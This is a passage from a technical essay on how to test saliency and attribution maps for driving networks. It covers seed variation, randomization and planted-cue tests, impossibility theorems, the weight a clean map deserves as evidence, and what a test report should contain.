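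Random sampling in the attribution method can cause as much disagreement as retraining. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one seed for training and another for choosing the background examples that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They changed one seed at a time on four tabular datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 rows each, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the two with about 45,000. In one example, two SHAP runs on the same network and loan application shared none of their top three features. Driving data are very different from loan applications, but the result is a good reason to rerun the attribution method on the same network before training more.

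Summaries over many images may be steadier across retrained networks than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) measured correlations between the attribution scores that networks assign to image regions. The correlations were stable across training seeds for two image classifiers. Such a summary could show that a group of networks tends to use guardrails, but not why one car braked in a particular frame.

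### A test with several seeds

1. Train at least five networks that differ only in their seeds, and check that they match in accuracy on new drives.
2. Compute every map twice and measure the similarity of the two runs.
3. Measure the similarity between the maps of different networks on the same frames.
4. Randomize each network's weights and compare its new maps with its original ones.
5. Make the same interventions for every network, such as erasing the guardrail, and record the change in steering.

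If five full training runs are impractical, the tester can fine-tune one pretrained network five times. These networks share a starting point, so they may vary less than networks trained from scratch, but they can still vary a lot. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained classifier 30 times, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

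Suppose the average similarity between maps is 0.95 for repeated explanations of the same network, 0.45 for networks trained from different seeds, and 0.40 for trained and randomized networks. The first figure shows that sampling noise is small. Retraining alone lowers the similarity to 0.45, although the networks drive equally well. Randomization, which destroys everything a network has learned, lowers it by only another 0.05. A tester who hadn't compared seeds would see only the large drop from 0.95 to 0.40 and pass the attribution method.

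The randomization test therefore shows that the map depends on the weights, but gives little evidence about whether it reflects what the network learned. A useless method could get the same result by drawing the edges in the frame and adding a random pattern computed from the network's weights. Repeating the explanation would give an identical map, while any change to the weights would produce a new pattern. If the similarities were instead 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, the drop after randomization would be much more informative, because working networks would have similar maps and random ones would not.

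A figure of 0.45 between seeds doesn't mean that the method has failed, since the networks may depend on different cues. Interventions can separate these explanations. Take two of the networks, A and B, on a frame where integrated gradients gives the following scores in degrees:

| Measurement | Lane line, A | Guardrail, A | Lane line, B | Guardrail, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map score | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
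| Effect of removal if the networks differ | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Effect of removal if the method is unstable | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

In the second row, each map is accurate for its own network, so the difference between the maps is useful. In the third row, both networks steer by the lane line, but B's map is wrong. A's map is right on this frame, perhaps by luck.

Real results will often be a mixture of the two. With $s_o$ the map's score for object $o$ and $e_o$ the measured effect of removing it, the tester can compute

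$$\operatorname{corr}\big(s_o^A-s_o^B,\; e_o^A-e_o^B\big)$$

over many objects and frames. A value near 1 means that the maps differ where the networks differ. A value near zero points to an unstable method, provided the effects differ by more than the noise floor. If they don't, the networks behave alike on these objects, and any large difference between the maps comes from the method. Each network also needs its own control edit on an empty patch of road, because one may be more sensitive to editing marks than another.

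Stable maps need the same check, because a method such as VisualBackProp can give identical maps for networks that steer by different objects.

### Intervals over images and over seeds

An interval calculated over images, like those in the traffic-sign study, treats the trained network as fixed. Suppose five seeds give mean pixel ratios of 0.62, 0.70, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.64. If the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, then 10,000 independent images give a 95% interval of about ±0.004 for each network. The standard deviation between the five means is 0.045, so the interval for the average over seeds is

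$$0.64 \pm 2.78\times\frac{0.045}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.64 \pm 0.06$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier from the $t$ distribution for five values. This interval is about 14 times wider.

Which interval is right depends on the claim. For a claim about the one network in the car, the narrow interval is correct as long as the images are independent. For a claim about an architecture or a training dataset, the engineer needs the interval over seeds. The next network trained in the same way could vary even more than the average does. Its expected range is

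$$0.64 \pm 2.78\times0.045\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.64 \pm 0.14$$

or from 0.50 to 0.78.

### New software versions

A software update usually changes more than the seed. Engineers may add training data, adjust the learning rate or compress the network to fit the car's computer. Even small changes can alter the maps. When Black and colleagues removed a single training example from Fashion MNIST, the average SSIM between the resulting networks' gradient maps was only 0.62. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, describe earlier work by Karimi and colleagues, which found that training settings strongly affected explanations in ways that didn't depend on the predictions, so a map can change even when the prediction stays the same.

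In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied one such change, pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. They trained classifiers on American and German traffic signs and scored the classifiers' gradient-based maps with the Gini index, which measures how concentrated a map is, and ROAD, which measures how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. They didn't measure how similar the maps were before and after pruning, or between seeds.

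For the VGG-16 classifier of American signs, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01. The maps may still have changed, because a bright patch could move from the sign to the background without affecting the index. With most kinds of pruning, accuracy fell faster in the ROAD test, and Suwal and colleagues conclude that pruning made the maps more faithful. The pruned networks may instead have been more sensitive to missing pixels in general, which removing pixels in random order would reveal. Either way, the ROAD result for the original network doesn't apply to the pruned one.

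Suppose an engineer has confirmed by intervention that version 1 steers by the lane line and that its maps show this. Even if version 2 is equally accurate, it might steer by the guardrail, or it might still steer by the lane line but have misleading maps. But results that follow from the method's formula or the network's wiring still hold after retraining. VisualBackProp will ignore the fully connected layers in every version, and a disconnected rear camera will have no influence as long as it stays disconnected.

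Retesting takes much less work than the first test if the engineer keeps the original frames and their edited copies. The engineer runs each new version on the same images and compares its intervention effects with the spread measured across the original seeds. If removing the guardrail changed the steering by 0.1° to 0.4° across those seeds but changes it by 1.5° in the new version, the network probably depends on something new. If an update leaves the weights and the image processing untouched, the outputs and maps on these frames should be identical apart from rounding, and the earlier results still apply.

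## What the tests support as evidence

A good result supports only some of the claims people make with saliency maps, even if the driving network has not changed since its tests. The table shows what follows from each result, assuming the tester ran the test properly, for example by confirming that the network used the planted cue.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
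| Model randomization | The map depends on the randomized weights. It may still mark the wrong objects. | If the output changed a lot and the map didn't change at all, the map can't reveal faults in those layers. If the output hardly changed, nothing follows. |
| Data randomization | The map depends partly on what the network learned from the true labels. | Either the method is at fault or both networks depend on the same objects. An intervention can show which. |
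| Planted cue | The method can reveal this kind of cue in this kind of network. | The method can miss such a cue, so a clean map is weak evidence that a similar cue has no influence. |
| Disconnected input | The method gives no credit to an input that can't affect the output. It may still rank the other inputs wrongly. | The method can mark things that have no influence. |
| Moving or removing objects | The map agrees with the measured effects for these objects in these frames. | The map is wrong about these objects, unless editing marks caused the effect or a second object hid it. |
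| Comparing attribution methods | Very little, because similar methods can share an error. | The methods answer different questions, or at least one is wrong. |
| Comparing retrained networks | The maps are stable across seeds. They may be wrong in the same way every time. | The networks depend on different things, or the method is unstable. |

A clear failure is often more conclusive than a pass, because a pass rules out only one defect. In model randomization, a clear failure means the map is identical before and after randomization, since a faithful map can stay similar when the same objects still dominate the output.

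### Three claims about one map

Suppose the saliency map for a steering network is bright on the lane line and dark on the guardrail. An engineer might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the network uses the lane line, that it doesn't use the guardrail, or that it "attends to the right things".

A single good intervention can establish that the network uses the lane line. If erasing the line changes the steering clearly more than erasing a similar patch of empty road, the line matters in that frame. The saliency map is useful for choosing what to erase.

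The claim about the guardrail is much broader, because it covers every frame in which the car might pass one. If an intervention that removes the guardrail has no measurable effect in any of 300 independent clips, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar clips with an effect is about $3/300$, or 1%. Saliency maps that don't highlight the guardrail in those clips give no such limit unless the engineer knows how often the method misses a guardrail that has an effect.

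The tests can miss something the network relies on. The frames may not include the conditions in which it relies on the guardrail, such as fog. The score may be zero because another object is enough to produce the same output, as with the red light and the lead car. The network may also use something with no outline to highlight, such as the overall brightness of the frame.

The claim that the network "attends to the right things" can be tested only after someone lists the right and wrong things. It then becomes a set of claims that the network uses some objects and doesn't use others. The list of wrong things can always grow, so most of the testing concerns negative claims, which saliency maps support least well.

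### Cues that nobody suspects

In planted-cue tests, the tester usually knows where to look. An engineer reviewing a real network doesn't know which cue to look for, or whether there is one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. It used three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared with the youngest age group.

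To confirm that a network used a cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as using the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. It counted as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. The researchers then compared maps using SSIM. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
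|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks against each other, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so a bright tag was weak evidence that a network used it. For the gradient on dog photographs, the clean network's maps were even more similar to a map of the tag alone (0.76) than those of the network that used the tag (0.71).

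These scores should be read with some caution. A map of a small tag is mostly blank, and blank areas can raise SSIM. The clean networks may also have responded to the tag a little without changing their predicted class, in which case some of the attribution to the tag was correct.

The third row represents an engineer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the cue in this situation. The gradient maps of the two networks had a similarity of only 0.37, but maps can differ that much between two clean networks trained with different seeds, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the cue caused the difference. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about the cue.

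They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a network that relied on a planted cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median rating was the same whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The maps may have made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale rather than a rejection.

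The paper recommends confirming a suspected visible cue by mapping images that contain it, using the class that the cue predicts as the output to explain. For a car that may brake for pedestrians pictured in advertisements, this means mapping the brake output on frames that show such advertisements. Maps of ordinary motorway frames would probably reveal nothing.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticized the similarity scores. In a simulated test, perfect maps scored 1.000 for agreement with the planted cue, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

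Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from a map whether the network uses the cue. For each cue, they trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, 100 that used the cue and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on integrated-gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the rest. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on another. On the second dataset, it was just as accurate for images that contained neither the cue nor the class associated with it, although people could see no obvious sign of the cue in those maps.

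This is good evidence that a planted cue can affect maps in ways that people miss. It doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the classifier learned from networks with the same cue, so someone had to know about the cue to build the classifier. Training the classifier on many planted cues and testing it on a new one would better show whether it can find a cue that nobody suspects.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

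*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) gives a more basic reason to doubt a clean map. The paper covers the case where someone sees only the attribution scores for one input and wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed slightly, such as whether steering would change if the guardrail were a little brighter.

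Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the feature matters, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case over all the networks under consideration. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, the theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to be better than guessing. A method is complete if its scores sum to the network's output minus its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are both complete and linear.

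The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the small range in question. It further assumes that the set of possible networks can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks can do this if they are large enough.

The main step of the proof is short. Take a network whose output depends only on feature $j$, through a function $g$. Linearity and completeness then fix the feature's score:

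$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[g(X_j)\big]$$

where the average is over the baseline. The question concerns only the shape of $g$ near $x_j$. By changing $g$ elsewhere, one can give $\phi_j$ any value without affecting the correct answer.

Suppose the guardrail has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. In network A, the steering due to the guardrail rises steadily with brightness and reaches 2° at 0.8. In network B, it reaches 2° at a brightness of 0.4 and then stays flat. Integrated gradients gives the guardrail a score of 2° in both networks, although making the guardrail slightly brighter changes the steering only in A. In network C, the steering due to the guardrail rises and then falls steeply, passing through zero at 0.8. The guardrail's score is therefore zero, even though a small change in its brightness would change the steering a lot.

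In this example, the theorem does not rule out using the map to find out what would happen with a black guardrail. The score of 2° is exactly right for both A and B, but the engineer could get the same answer without a map by running the network on both versions of the frame.

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the gradient can distinguish A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the question perfectly when the change is small enough, but their proof doesn't cover large changes, such as removing the guardrail.

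### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

We may learn little about trained networks from a worst case over all possible networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for a simple family of functions, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear method can give the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attribution scores with the effects of changing single features.

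SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on the three image datasets. This is a reason for caution with camera networks, although the experiments treated single pixels as features, whereas an engineer usually adds up the scores over a whole vehicle. Adding them up may cancel much of the noise, but the theorem extends to groups of features, so the theoretical problem remains.

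Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make precise the earlier point that a single explanation reveals little about a complex network. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. A gradient is uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, but informative if the slope and curvature are known to be small. For example, suppose the steering angle changes at a rate of 2° per unit of brightness at the current input, and this rate changes by at most 4° per unit for each unit of brightness. If brightness changes by 0.1, the gradient predicts a 0.2° change in steering, with an error of at most 0.02°. If brightness changes by 1, it predicts a 2° change, but the error could also be 2°.

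*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes networks with built-in explanations based on groups of features. It calls the earlier result unsurprising, since nobody should expect a list of scores to describe a highly nonlinear function. Its own theorem shows that separate scores also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring such features together. A driving engineer could give one score to a vehicle and its shadow, but that score wouldn't show which of them the network uses.

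*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when several equally good networks rank those features differently. The networks that relied 90% and 20% on the lane line are a simple case, because any single ranking for both must be wrong for one of them.

None of these results rules out testing a method on networks whose behaviour is known. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a direct version of this approach, which is to define the question precisely and run the network many times. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random trials within a range $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

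$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=10°$ per unit of brightness, $\delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25°$, 30 runs detect the effect about 96% of the time. The number of runs grows very quickly when several features can change at once. For 10 pixels, their own example needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

### How much a clean map should change the odds

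A trial on planted cues can measure how often a saliency method misses a cue or raises a false alarm. No theorem can give these rates for trained networks. In an invented example, a developer trains 20 steering networks that use a coloured roadside board and 20 that don't, and confirms by intervention which ones use it. Reviewers flag any network whose maps mark the board, which turns out to be 16 of the 20 that use it and 6 of the 20 that don't.

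Now suppose that, before anyone looks at its maps, a new network has a 20% chance of using such a cue. Out of 1,000 networks like it, 200 would use the cue, and the maps would miss it in 40. The other 800 wouldn't use it, and 560 of them would have clean maps. After a clean map, the chance that the network uses the cue is therefore

$$\frac{200\times\frac{4}{20}}{200\times\frac{4}{20}+800\times\frac{14}{20}} = \frac{40}{600} \approx 6.7\%$$

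A network with a flagged map has a $160/400$, or 40%, chance of using the cue, so most flags would still be wrong. If the reviewers had flagged only 10 of the 20 networks that used the cue, a clean map would lower the chance that a network uses it from 20% to only about 15%.

Forty networks are expensive to train but give only rough estimates. The exact 95% interval for the detection rate, 16 out of 20, runs from 56% to 94%. If the false-alarm rate is held at 30%, the chance after a clean map could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The interval for the false-alarm rate is also wide, from 12% to 54%. If the true rates were 56% for detection and 54% for false alarms, a clean map would lower the chance only to about 19%.

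An engineer can't make up for this by collecting more clean maps from the same network. If the method misses the cue in one frame because it responds poorly to that kind of object, it will probably miss the cue in the next frame too. The trial measured error rates for whole networks, so each network counts once, no matter how many frames the reviewers saw.

Even an excellent result for one cue is weak evidence that the network "attends to the right things". If there are 10 possible wrong cues, each with an independent 6.7% chance of being in use after a clean map, the chance that the network uses none of them is $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%.

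Whether the trial applies to natural cues is also a serious question. A planted board is compact and brightly coloured, and the developer selected networks that clearly used it. A natural cue may be a faint change in road texture that the network uses only in the rain. In Adebayo and colleagues' work, methods that could reveal a tag did poorly with a blurred background. Suppose half of all natural cues resemble the board and the maps detect these 80% of the time, but detect the other half no more often than they raise false alarms. The overall detection rate is then 55%, and a clean map lowers the chance that the network uses such a cue from 20% to about 14%.

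A better trial would include several kinds of cue, such as a long coloured kerb, a slight change in brightness and a cue that matters only in fog. The developer should report the detection rate for each. Reviewers shouldn't know which cue to look for unless the trial is meant to test only for suspected cues. The trial still wouldn't show whether reviewers can detect natural cues that resemble none of the planted ones.

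### Supporting evidence or a source of hypotheses

The argument for accepting tested maps as evidence is that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, provided its error rates are known. In the example, a clean map reduced the chance of a fault by two thirds. Interventions also have errors, because editing leaves marks and a second object can hide an effect. They cover only the objects someone thought to remove, whereas a map covers the whole frame. If a method has predicted the effects of removal well in several hundred edited scenes, it seems unreasonable to ignore its maps of similar, unedited scenes.

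*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning, found that many researchers used the maps to explain an agent's behaviour. It recommended using them instead to form hypotheses that an intervention could prove wrong. For a car, "the network looks at the van" is too vague to test, but an experiment could contradict "removing the van will reduce the left steering by at least 1°".

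This position is strong because removing the van and measuring the steering directly tests whether the van affects it, and may need only a few runs of the network. After that test, it matters little whether the map highlights the van. A map can also be badly wrong in a real planner. In PlanT 2.0, removing the single object that attention selected on a straight road usually had no measurable effect.

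Suppose that, in the invented example, an intervention detects a cue 95% of the time, raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and makes errors independently of the map. A positive intervention alone raises the chance that the network uses the cue from 20% to 83%. Combined with a flagged map, it raises the chance to 93%. A negative intervention alone lowers the chance to 1.3%, and combined with a clean map, it lowers the chance to about 0.4%. The map adds some evidence, but the intervention provides most of it.

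The case for using saliency maps only to suggest hypotheses therefore looks stronger for objects that an engineer can name and edit. It is more reasonable to treat a tested map as evidence when there are too many frames to edit, or when nobody has thought to list the possible cue. Even then, the map should get only as much weight as its trial supports. Without a trial on similar networks and cues, a map that doesn't highlight a cue shouldn't count as evidence that the cue has no influence.

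### What a test report should contain

Two existing proposals cover part of what a reader needs. *Saliency Cards* (2022) describes attribution methods using ten attributes, grouped into how a method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider of each explanation state what a user can and can't conclude from it. In one example, the provider tells a loan applicant that the advice to save more holds only while certain other details stay the same.

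Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables of personal data, but a driving report can use the same kind of statement. For example: "Removing the guardrail changed the steering by less than 0.3° in all 300 daytime clips. We did not test night or snow." To let a reader judge such a statement, the report should include:

1. **The claim.** State which object the network uses or doesn't use, for which output, and in what driving conditions.
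2. **The network.** Identify the exact version, including its image processing, and give the number of retrained networks if the claim covers more than one.
3. **The map.** Give the attribution method, layer, baseline, reference value and number of random samples, and explain any rescaling.
4. **The frames.** Explain how the tester chose them, how many independent clips they came from, and whether the choice came before anyone saw the maps.
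5. **The controls.** Report the noise floor and the scores for a random map, an edge detector and maps from mismatched frames.
6. **The randomization results.** For each set of randomized layers, show the change in the output beside the change in the map. For shuffled labels, include the training error.
7. **The planted-cue trial.** Describe each cue and the proof that the networks used it. Give hits and false alarms as counts with intervals, along with the rule for flagging a map and what the reviewers knew.
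8. **The interventions.** List every edit and its measured effect, including objects with low map scores, and provide the edited frames and control edits.
9. **The unfavourable results.** Include failed tests, excluded frames, and any attribution methods or settings that the tester tried and then dropped.
10. **The limits.** Name the cues and conditions that the tests didn't cover, and the changes to the network that would require a new test.
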